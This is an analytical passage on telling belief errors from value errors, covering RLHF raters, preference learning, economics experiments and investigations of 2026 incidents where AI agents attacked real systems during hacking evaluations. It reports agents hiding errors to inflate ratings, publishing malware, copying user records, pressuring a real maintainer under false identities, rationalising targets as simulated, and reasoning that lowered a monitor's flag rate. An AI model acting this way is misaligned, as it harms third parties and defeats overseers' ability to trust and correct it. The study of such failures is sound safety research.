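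In the main example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent hides it, while not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks the agent either hid a failure, with credence *p*, or didn't try. The rater therefore values that log at −6*p*, which is higher than −5 whenever *p* is below 5/6. As a result, the agent will learn to hide its failures unless the rater is very suspicious.

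Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the log is normally silent when an installation succeeds, but the rater takes silence to mean that the agent didn't try, the agent may learn to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. It makes the rater underestimate the agent less, but the outcome is worse by the rater's own values. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent earns a better rating by making the rater overestimate it more, for example by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any suboptimal policy that RLHF ranks above an optimal one must involve at least one of these two faults.

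An algorithm given the rater's beliefs could attribute the rating to what the rater thought had happened. In the 2017 experiment, it would infer that the raters liked the ball being grasped, and reward that instead. But knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the algorithm can't infer from the ratings whether the rater would mind. Lang and colleagues tested standard RLHF and an algorithm given the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the other algorithm found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case fitted several reward functions.

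Lang and colleagues prove that, when only one reward function fits the ratings, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate's results, in which a tiny error could make an algorithm's inferences badly wrong, concern cases where several reward functions fit.

Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every detail of what an AI did, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and assume that the rater adds up the value of each feature they think is present. The ratings then determine the rater's values if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If a rater always thinks that an agent installed either both of two programs or neither, for example, the ratings show only the programs' combined value. The algorithm doesn't need an exact model of the rater's beliefs, as long as its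 model is flexible enough to include the true one and the ratings still determine the rater's values. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

### People whose beliefs are still improving

Most of these methods treat a person's beliefs as fixed, but people often learn while an algorithm is observing them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what can be guaranteed when they do, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In one of their examples, a system recommends films to a woman who is still finding out which ones she likes. She learns how much she enjoyed each film, but the system observes only her choices.

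Suppose first that we know only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can then match her results by recommending whatever she chose last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than hers. But the system repeats her mistakes one step later, so its choices improve only as fast as hers.

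The system may learn nothing else about her tastes. If she always picks thrillers, she may love them and dislike everything else, or she may like every genre equally. She is a no-regret learner either way, and no single estimate can be close to both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a no-regret learner for whom the algorithm's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. This matters when thrillers are unavailable, because the system can't reliably predict what she would like second best.

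More is possible if she chooses noisily, by the Boltzmann rule, and her estimates of what she will enjoy approach the truth. Options she likes less still get chosen sometimes, and how often shows how much she likes them. If *p*(*a*) is the share of her choices that went to option *a*, the system estimates the difference in value between two options as

*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*) = (1/β) ln[*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*)]

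Suppose β is 1 and she will choose thrillers 60 per cent of the time and documentaries 10 per cent once she knows her own tastes. The true difference is ln 6, or 1.79. But at first she believes she loves documentaries, and her first 100 films include 50 documentaries and only 20 thrillers. The system's estimate is then −0.92, which has the wrong sign. If her beliefs are correct from then on, the estimate will rise to about 1.42 after another 1,000 films and 1.75 after 10,000, because her early mistakes will make up a shrinking share of the record.

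Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the total error in her estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the system's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires the system to know β, and it is weaker when she rarely picks some of the options. It is not yet known whether a similar guarantee holds for other measures of error.

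All these guarantees assume that her beliefs, or at least her choices, eventually become correct. They therefore don't cover an agent whose false belief keeps it choosing badly, such as the one that never tries the option worth 8. A system that recommended whatever this agent last chose would never suggest that option either.

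## Measuring or correcting beliefs directly

Instead of inferring a person's beliefs from their choices, we can ask what they believe, or change a belief and see whether the choice changes too. Suppose Fred opens box A, finds it empty and asks to swap it for box B. He would do this with a probability of about 0.95 if he wanted the diamond, and about 0.05 if he liked box A itself. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he wanted the diamond is now

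(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

Unlike his original request for box A, which both explanations predicted, the swap helps to tell them apart.

If Fred keeps the empty box, the same calculation gives only a 0.05 chance that he wanted the diamond, but this conclusion is less reliable. Finding box A empty may make him suspect a trick, and if he thinks box B is probably empty too, he may not bother to swap. Suppose this lowers his probability of swapping to 0.5 if he wanted the diamond. The chance that he wanted it would still be 0.91 if he swapped, but it would rise to 0.34 if he kept box A.

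It would be easier to ask Fred where he thinks the diamond is. If he says B and still asks for A, he doesn't want the diamond. If he says A, he may want either the diamond or the box, and we would still have to see whether he swaps.

### Asking for probabilities

Economists long preferred to study only people's choices, and assumed that their beliefs were correct. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that economists should instead ask people how probable they think different outcomes are. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player a share of some money. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that proposers care about fairness.

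Manski considers proposers with two kinds of wants and three kinds of beliefs. A selfish proposer wants as much money as possible, while a fair one wants the product of the two players' payoffs to be as large as possible. With £12 to divide, they would make these offers:

| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: rises from 50% for nothing to 100% for £6 | £3 | £6 |
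| Moderate: rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for £6 | £6 | £6 |
| Pessimistic: rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for £12 | £6 | £8 |

Four of the six players offer half, which is £6. If we also know what a player believes, an offer of £6 shows that an optimist is fair and that a pessimist is selfish. But moderates offer £6 whether they are fair or selfish, so even an honest answer about their beliefs wouldn't tell us which they are. We could find out by telling them that the other player has to accept. A selfish moderate would then offer nothing, and a fair one would still offer £6.

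Experimenters can also set people's beliefs from the start. One experiment in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) replaces the other students with robots, so the researchers know what each participant believes about how the others will behave. This would work less well in the ultimatum game, because a fair-minded proposer may see no need to be fair to a robot.

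Manski objects to assuming correct beliefs mainly because people rarely have the means to acquire them. A teenager trying to work out how much a degree will raise her earnings faces the same problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. A researcher who makes the wrong assumption about people's beliefs can also misjudge their values. For example, if teenagers ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, a researcher who assumes they allow for it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

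He recommends asking for a percentage because people differ in what they mean by "fairly likely". People use the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5, although critics predicted that they would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Juster found that people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes or no answers did. *Measuring Subjective Expectations in Developing Countries* reports that people in those countries can generally answer such questions too, and that their answers help to predict what they do.

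Researchers check the answers in two ways. They look for contradictions, such as a worker who gives a 30 per cent chance of losing her job within a year but 20 per cent within two years. They also compare the answers with events, to see whether about 30 per cent of the people who say "30 per cent" do lose their jobs. This comparison can't test whether people report their beliefs honestly, because answers that don't match events may be either insincere or sincere reports of false beliefs, and the false beliefs are what we want to investigate.

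### Paying for honest answers

A researcher can reward honesty by paying people less the larger the square of their error. Suppose Fred's credence that the diamond is in A is 0.7, and we pay him £1 minus the square of the gap between his answer and the truth (1 if it is in A, 0 if not). He expects to earn 79p if he says 0.7, 70p if he says 1, and 75p if he says 0.5, so he does best by answering honestly.

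Manski notes that this works only if people don't mind risk and can work out which answer pays best. Answering 0.7 gets Fred either 91p or 51p, but answering 0.5 gets him 75p for certain, which a cautious man might prefer. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, study the remedy of paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. Answering 0.7 would then give Fred a 91 or 51 per cent chance of the prize. If he maximises expected utility, he will care only about his overall chance of winning, so his best answer is again the honest one.

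Neither scheme works for Mr Smith, the surgeon who would value money half as much if his wife died in her operation. If he is paid by squared error, he does best by reporting her chance of survival as two in three instead of the one in two he believes. This is the same wrong figure that the decision theorist inferred from his bets. The lottery doesn't help, because the prize would also be worth half as much to him if she died. Paying for an answer turns it into a bet, with the same problems. Asking him without payment avoids these problems, but gives him no financial reason to answer carefully.

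Payment by squared error also requires the researcher to find out what happened, which is often impractical in surveys. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method for cases where nobody can know the truth. It gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Prelec shows that truthful answers then have the highest expected score, even for people who think they are in a minority.

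### What employees knew about their health insurance

In *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, Handel and Kolstad (2015) used a survey to find out how much of people's apparent fear of risk was ignorance. They studied an American firm with over 50,000 employees, who could choose between two health plans. The comprehensive plan paid nearly all medical costs. The other plan made a family pay the first $3,750 of its costs and a tenth of the rest, up to a total of $6,250, but the firm put $3,750 into a savings account for the family. A family that chose this plan would end the year between $3,750 better off and $2,500 worse off, before counting a tax break on further savings.

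About 60 per cent of employees would have gained from the savings plan in 2011 if they had made moderate use of the tax break, but only 11 per cent were in it. Someone who looked only at these choices would conclude that the employees were very afraid of risk.

Handel and Kolstad sent a survey to 4,500 employees and got 1,661 replies, which they linked to each person's choice of plan and medical claims. The comprehensive plan and the savings plan covered the same doctors and treatments. After weighting the replies to match the firm's workforce, they estimated that 35 per cent of employees knew this, 12 per cent thought the comprehensive plan covered more, and most of the rest were unsure. Of those who knew, 23 per cent chose the savings plan, compared with 6 per cent of those who thought the comprehensive plan covered more. About the same share of each group would have gained from the savings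 plan.

The researchers expressed the average employee's attitude to risk as the largest loss that person would accept on a coin toss that could win them $1,000. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000.

| What the estimate allows for | Largest loss accepted |
|---|---|
| Health risks only | $367 |
| Health risks and reluctance to change plans | $813 |
| Health risks and survey answers | $914 |
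| All three | $920 |

Adding the survey answers to the basic estimate removes most of the apparent risk aversion. Accounting for reluctance to change plans, measured by comparing existing employees with new ones, also removes much of it. The two effects overlap, perhaps because people who don't understand a new plan tend to stay with their old one.

The difference mattered because the firm was about to withdraw the comprehensive plan. On the basic estimate, the extra risk would cost each employee the equivalent of $511 on average. Allowing for reluctance to change plans reduces this to $148, and adding the survey answers reduces it to $62. An employee who had chosen the comprehensive plan only because of a false belief about doctors would not lose access to any doctors, since both plans had the same ones.

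However, the employees answered the survey after choosing a plan, and what they wanted may have affected what they knew. Coulter, Dobrzynski and colleagues (2016) point out in a review of the study that someone who has decided against a plan gains little by remembering its details. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, also argues that people look for information about options they already consider viable. Handel and Kolstad found that people who had just joined the savings plan knew about as much as longer-standing members, so members probably hadn't learned about the plan mainly by using it. But they might have read about it because they already liked the idea.

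Some of the answers also mixed beliefs with values. Employees who strongly disliked paperwork valued the savings plan at $139 less for every hour of paperwork they expected. The expected number of hours is a belief, but the dislike is a value and would remain even if the belief were true. Handel and Kolstad therefore calculated the effects of withdrawing the comprehensive plan both with and without the burden of paperwork.

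### Telling shoppers what light bulbs cost

A survey can show that people with false beliefs choose differently, but those people may differ in other ways too. An experimenter can avoid this problem by correcting the beliefs of a randomly chosen group. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) did this in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* to find out whether Americans bought incandescent light bulbs because they didn't realise how much the bulbs cost to run.

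The researchers gave 1,533 people $10 each to spend online. Participants chose between one compact fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 different combinations of prices. Some then read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity. The others read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in use. Everyone then chose at the same prices again, though a few had skipped the first round. The researchers picked one choice at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to take every choice seriously.

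The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescent ones, by an average of $2.30. At normal prices, it raised the share who chose the fluorescent bulb by 12 percentage points, to about 77 per cent. The change in what people would pay is the better measure of their mistakes. Someone who used to need a $5 discount to choose the fluorescent bulb and now needs only $1 values it $4 more than before, but still buys the incandescent ones at normal prices.

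Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that ignorance and inattention could justify a subsidy of about $3 but not a ban, because many people still strongly preferred incandescent bulbs after reading the figures. This treats their remaining preference as a value, and some people do dislike fluorescent bulbs, which take time to warm up and contain mercury. But the people who still preferred incandescents may not have believed the figures, like Fred when he keeps the empty box. At the end of the information screen, participants had to type in the $40 saving. Only 64 per cent got it right first time, and 11 per cent still hadn't entered it after the researchers told them the answer. Leaving these people out hardly changed the average effect, but someone can type a number correctly without believing it.

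The researchers also ran an experiment in the shops of a large home-improvement chain. The information had no statistically significant effect on what people bought there, and the researchers could rule out an increase of much more than 5 points. Shoppers who weren't given the information may have found it elsewhere in the shop, or those who were given it may have been too distracted to use it.

### When information does more than inform

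Allcott and Taubinsky can treat the $2.30 as the size of people's mistakes only if the information corrected ignorance and inattention and did nothing else. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Participants might, for instance, have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. Similar pressure would also weaken the evidence from Fred's swap. If he felt foolish keeping an empty box, and would swap with a probability of 0.4 even if he liked it, then a swap would imply only a 0.70 chance that he wanted the diamond.

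As a check, some participants also read about the mercury and the warm-up time, which made it harder to guess what the researchers wanted. The information had a similar effect on them. But even without pressure to give the answer the researchers wanted, the $2.30 doesn't measure false beliefs alone, because it includes the effect on people who knew the running costs but hadn't thought about them.

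Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, review experiments of this kind in fields from household finance to politics. They recommend ways to measure how beliefs change and to deal with participants who try to please the experimenter. Information can also change what people are able to do. They note that someone who learns about an available loan may be able to borrow more, so a change in her choice wouldn't show that she had been wrong about an investment's returns.

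The most common way to calculate a belief's effect on a choice is to divide the change in the choice by the change in the belief. Suppose information about fluorescent bulbs raises people's estimate of the saving from a bulb by $20 on average, and raises what they will pay for it by $2. Each extra dollar of expected saving seems to raise what they will pay by 10 cents. But if the information also convinced them that the bulbs are better made, and this accounts for half of the $2, the right figure is 5 cents.

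*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI, uses this method and argues that such side effects are unlikely because people complete the survey quickly. A short survey leaves little time for outside news to interfere, but a single fact can still change several beliefs. Asking about the other beliefs before and after people learn the fact would help, if the researchers can guess which ones might change.

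*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) proposes changing beliefs without giving information. It uses anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. An arbitrary number gives people no facts from which to draw other conclusions. However, in the social security number experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, arbitrary numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. An anchor could therefore affect the choice directly, in which case the researcher would again overestimate the belief's effect.

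People's response also depends on whether they wanted the information. In the vaccine experiment, people changed their beliefs more when they received information they had selected themselves. An experiment that gives everyone the same facts may therefore produce little change in people who would never have looked for them, even if their choices rest on a false belief.

### A monkey's mistaken model of a cursor

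In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (2015), Golub, Yu and Chase trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to targets on a screen using only the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. The researchers had chosen the rule that turned this activity into movement, so they knew exactly how each pattern of activity would move the cursor. The monkeys nearly always reached the target, but sometimes by a roundabout route. When that happened, they might have lost interest, their neurons might have fired somewhat at random, or they might have had a wrong *internal model*, or expectation, of how their brain activity would move the cursor.

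To estimate each monkey's internal model, the researchers assumed that the monkey always aimed straight at the target from where it thought the cursor was. (It had to predict the cursor's position because what it saw took at least a tenth of a second to affect its motor cortex.) They then found the rule under which the recorded activity would have sent the cursor most nearly straight to the target, and tested it on other attempts. The mismatch between the inferred rule and the real one explained about 65 per cent of the error in the cursor's direction (70 per cent for one monkey and 59 for the other). If the cursor was heading 10 degrees wide of the target, for example, the monkey's activity would typically have sent it only about 3.5 degrees wide under the inferred rule.

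Random firing doesn't seem to explain this result. Golub and colleagues simulated monkeys that had the correct model but noisy neurons, and for these the inferred rule made the errors larger rather than smaller. The method revealed the real monkeys' false expectation when applied to recordings of tens of neurons, but it could not explain their errors when applied only to the cursor's movements.

Even with these recordings, the researchers had to assume what the monkeys wanted. If a monkey had consistently aimed to the left of the target for some other reason, the method would have attributed this to a wrong internal model. The 65 per cent is therefore evidence for a wrong model over random firing or loss of interest, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong model from a wrong aim. The evidence against a wrong aim is that the researchers had trained the monkeys to hit the targets, and the monkeys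 nearly always did.

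## Finding out why an AI agent acted badly

Golub and colleagues could attribute their monkeys' errors to a wrong expectation because they were fairly sure what the monkeys wanted. Investigators were less sure what several of Anthropic's Claude models wanted when, in 2026, the models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Some of the models had described those systems in their written reasoning as simulated. Their attacks were belief errors if they would have stopped on learning that the systems were real, and value errors if they would have carried on.

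Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in an exercise about a fictional company. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access. The instructions also didn't list which systems the model could attack.

Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's live database. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied its user records and deleted an account. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually broke into a third party's system.

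In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported the first three of these incidents and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this claim as too strong, because the company had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Three explanations and what they predict

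One explanation is an honest false belief, where the model weighed the evidence fairly, got the answer wrong, and would have stopped if it had known the truth. Another is a *motivated belief*, where the drive to finish the task pushes the model towards whatever conclusion lets it continue. The last is indifference, where the model would have gone ahead whether or not the target was real.

| Test | Honest false belief | Motivated belief | Indifference |
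|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same evidence to a copy that has no task | The copy makes the same mistake | The copy recognises real systems more often | No clear prediction |
| Strengthen the evidence that the target is real | The model changes its mind and stops | The model explains the evidence away and continues | The model continues, whatever it concludes |
| State outright that the target is real | It stops | It stops, or looks for another excuse | It continues |

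The explanations can each be partly true in the same case. For example, a model might care somewhat about avoiding harm to real people, but not enough to check carefully whether its actions will harm them.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

These models write out their reasoning between actions. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated what it saw as part of a simulation for 72 per cent of its actions. This doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because a model would write this whether its belief was honest or motivated. An indifferent model might write it too, if training had taught it that such remarks make an action acceptable.

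At one point, Mythos 5 noticed a sign that it was on the real internet. It wrote that publishing its software there would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. A completely indifferent agent would not have needed to decide whether the internet was real. In five other places, the model remarked that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, which sounds like indifference. But these remarks are weak evidence, because all five were about practical steps and none was about a harmful one.

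Such reasoning can also mislead the systems that watch for misconduct. An AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only what it did and saw, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

The researchers also questioned the models by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question and recording the answer. They could do this hundreds of times without affecting the original run. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. Evidence that the internet was real had grown over the same period, so an honest observer's figure should have risen. The answers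 also depended on the model's notes to itself. After it summarised its earlier work for the second time, the figure rose again to about 40 per cent.

When Mythos 5 admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases it took this back and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself.

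Even if we accept the estimate of a 5 per cent chance that the target is real, going ahead with the whole plan makes sense only for an agent that gives limited weight to harm. Suppose that finishing the exercise has a value of 1 if the target is simulated, and attacking a real target has a value of −*H*. Going ahead has a positive expected utility only if 0.95 is more than 0.05*H*, so *H* must be below 19. At 1 per cent, *H* need only be below 99. Lowering the estimate therefore made the same plan look compatible with much more concern for other people. But someone who thinks that publishing malicious software is more than 99 times as bad as failing an exercise should have stopped at either figure.

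A model's answers to questions can also be unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise, so it may have been telling its operators what suited the task. Leading questions can have the opposite effect and make a model admit too much. The researchers told the internal research model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, then asked if this was biased. The model admitted at least some bias in every answer and fully admitted it in 60 per cent, but a sycophantic model might have said the same about sound reasoning.

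### Showing the evidence out of context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it each output from the incident separately and asked if it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be from a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1 per cent of the time. That figure barely changes without the 27 per cent of actions where the model ignored the question of whether the system was real.

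A difference of this kind doesn't have to mean bias, because the model in the incident had read that it had no internet access. Suppose it therefore put the chance that the internet was real at 1 per cent, and that each output was four times as likely if the internet was real as if it was simulated. After one output, a copy that started at 50 per cent would be at 80 per cent, while the model in the incident would be at 4 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly. But if the outputs were independent, the model in the incident should have reached 72 per cent after four of them and near certainty after ten, and Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions.

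An agent can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the simulation is perfect. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could be evidence against the simulation, just as nothing AIXI sees while following its policy can be evidence against the threat of hell. The internal research model reached roughly this position when it decided it was inside a sealed replica. But such a replica is improbable to begin with, because copying the whole internet for one hacking exercise would be extremely expensive.

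The research model did investigate whether its environment was real, using about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Some of the evidence was mixed, such as implausibly fast replies. The model treated 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real system, compared with 66 per cent for a copy that saw the same items one at a time. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75 per cent of the time, so its original conclusion was not due to chance.

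These comparisons show that the context changed how the models interpreted the evidence, but the context included both the statement about internet access and a task to finish. Giving a copy of the model the statement without the task would help distinguish an understandable starting assumption from a motivated one.

### Editing the evidence and rerunning

Rerunning an AI agent comes close to testing the definition of a belief error directly, because researchers can return the same agent to the same situation and change one thing. In an information experiment on people, they have to compare different people.

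Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from two points before it had published anything, adding technical signs that the internet was real. At the second point, where the model was about to commit to the plan, the signs raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the signs. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

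This looks like indifference, but the model's behaviour changed after a blunter correction. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and not part of the exercise, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route. In 22 per cent of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. A completely indifferent agent would have ignored the line. However, the model may have taken the line as a hint that attacking the host was forbidden, so we can't be sure that it stopped out of concern for real people.

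A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90 per cent of reruns when it came just before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue, which is hard to explain by either a false belief or a fixed set of values.

The internal research model stopped its attack in the original run after recognising a real company's name, which seemed to show that it would not knowingly harm anyone. But when the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The figure fell to zero when they replaced the company's details with ones that looked fake. They also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. When they wrote that the target was real, the model stopped every time. It never stopped when they wrote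 that the target was simulated, and it stopped in 14 per cent of cases when the opening was neutral.

So the research model behaved well once it accepted that its target was real, as an agent with an honest or a motivated false belief would. But the 100 per cent figure comes from putting that conclusion into the model's reasoning, so it shows what the model does after reaching the conclusion. The 5.5 per cent figure suggests that the model seldom reached that conclusion, or seldom acted on it, unaided. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120. But if whatever kept it going through one set of ten actions also kept it going through the next, it might never have stopped.

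Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It said that it was dealing with a real company in 89 per cent of its answers, but in 75 per cent it also said that it had permission. The researchers reran it with four versions of the evidence:

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Took more intrusive action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
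| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already believed that it was. An investigator who tried only that correction would have called the attack a value error. The evidence about permission corrected the belief that the attack seems to have depended on. A rerun can therefore show that an agent's values were not at fault only if the investigator identifies the right belief to correct.

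That doesn't make Opus 4.7 blameless, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. The operator's note is also ambiguous evidence. It contained an order as well as a fact, so an obedient agent that cared nothing for the company would have stopped too.

### Reading internal activations

Researchers can also look for signs of a belief that the model never wrote down. Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 had explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's description suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool measured how closely the model's activity resembled the activity that usually comes before a given word. Activity associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared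 at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in comparable text.

These readings fit a model with unspoken doubts, but the first tool sometimes produces false descriptions. Applying it to a run in which the internet really was simulated would show how often it wrongly suggests "real". The researchers also applied it to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. In 103 of them, about 4 per cent, the tool repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". They point out that the model was writing a justification at the time, so the tool may have been describing the text rather than a hidden motive. They treat the results as weak evidence. Even a reliable sign of doubt would not show whether the doubt influenced what the model did.

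### The UK incident

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the model couldn't have inferred from a lack of access that everything it reached was fake. In August AISI said it couldn't be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

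AISI returned to the question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own work. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulated environment, and separately asked it about the attack.

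With about four clarifications, the agent said in most of its answers that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three out of 25. The difference suggests that a lack of facts was not why the agent had continued the attack.

This is stronger evidence against an honest false belief than Anthropic's reruns, in which one unambiguous line stopped the original plan. Where the corrections were placed may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while AISI's clarifications were in a long summary and the model then had up to 50 turns to drift away from them. The model also treated the maintainer as real when answering questions but as an acceptable target when acting, and it is unclear which response we should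 count as its belief. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model behave well when answering questions but not during long, difficult tasks.

They also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to be there whether the maintainer is real or not, and its presence should not change the probability that the maintainer is simulated. In 34 per cent of answers, the model argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so its designers must control the maintainer. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which is what the model needed to establish. In 12 per cent, it treated a date in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although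 the current year was 2026.

The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid reason, all for thinking that the model was in a simulation. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, particularly since Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable models did. But the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone defending a sincere conclusion tends to list arguments for it. The model's training could also explain the pattern, since many training environments are simulations, as Anthropic notes, and a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Giving the model a task it could finish only if its target were real would help to decide between the two explanations. If its reasoning were motivated, it would start finding reasons to think the target real, but if it had a habit of assuming simulations, it would go on assuming them.

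Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. Restraint wasn't always a sign of good values, as GPT-5.5's main stated reason for holding back was that the attack was impractical. GPT-6 Astra's runs are especially hard to interpret because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of them that the results it was seeing were fabricated. A simulation can't show how a model treats targets it believes to be real if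 the model recognises that they aren't. Several newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its four incidents, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it isn't a second opinion on why the models acted as they did.

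### Failures that change from run to run

Some failures may not come from a stable belief or value. *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) divides a model's errors into *bias*, the part that repeats from run to run, and *variance*, the part that changes. It reports that errors become less consistent as models reason longer.

The split is simple when the outcome is yes or no. Score a harmful action as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and suppose the right score is always 0. If the model acts harmfully with probability *p*, its average squared error is *p*, which divides into

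*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns from the point where it was about to commit itself to its plan, so variance accounts for 55 per cent of its error there. The internal research model continued its attack in 94.5 per cent of reruns, so variance accounts for only 5.5 per cent.

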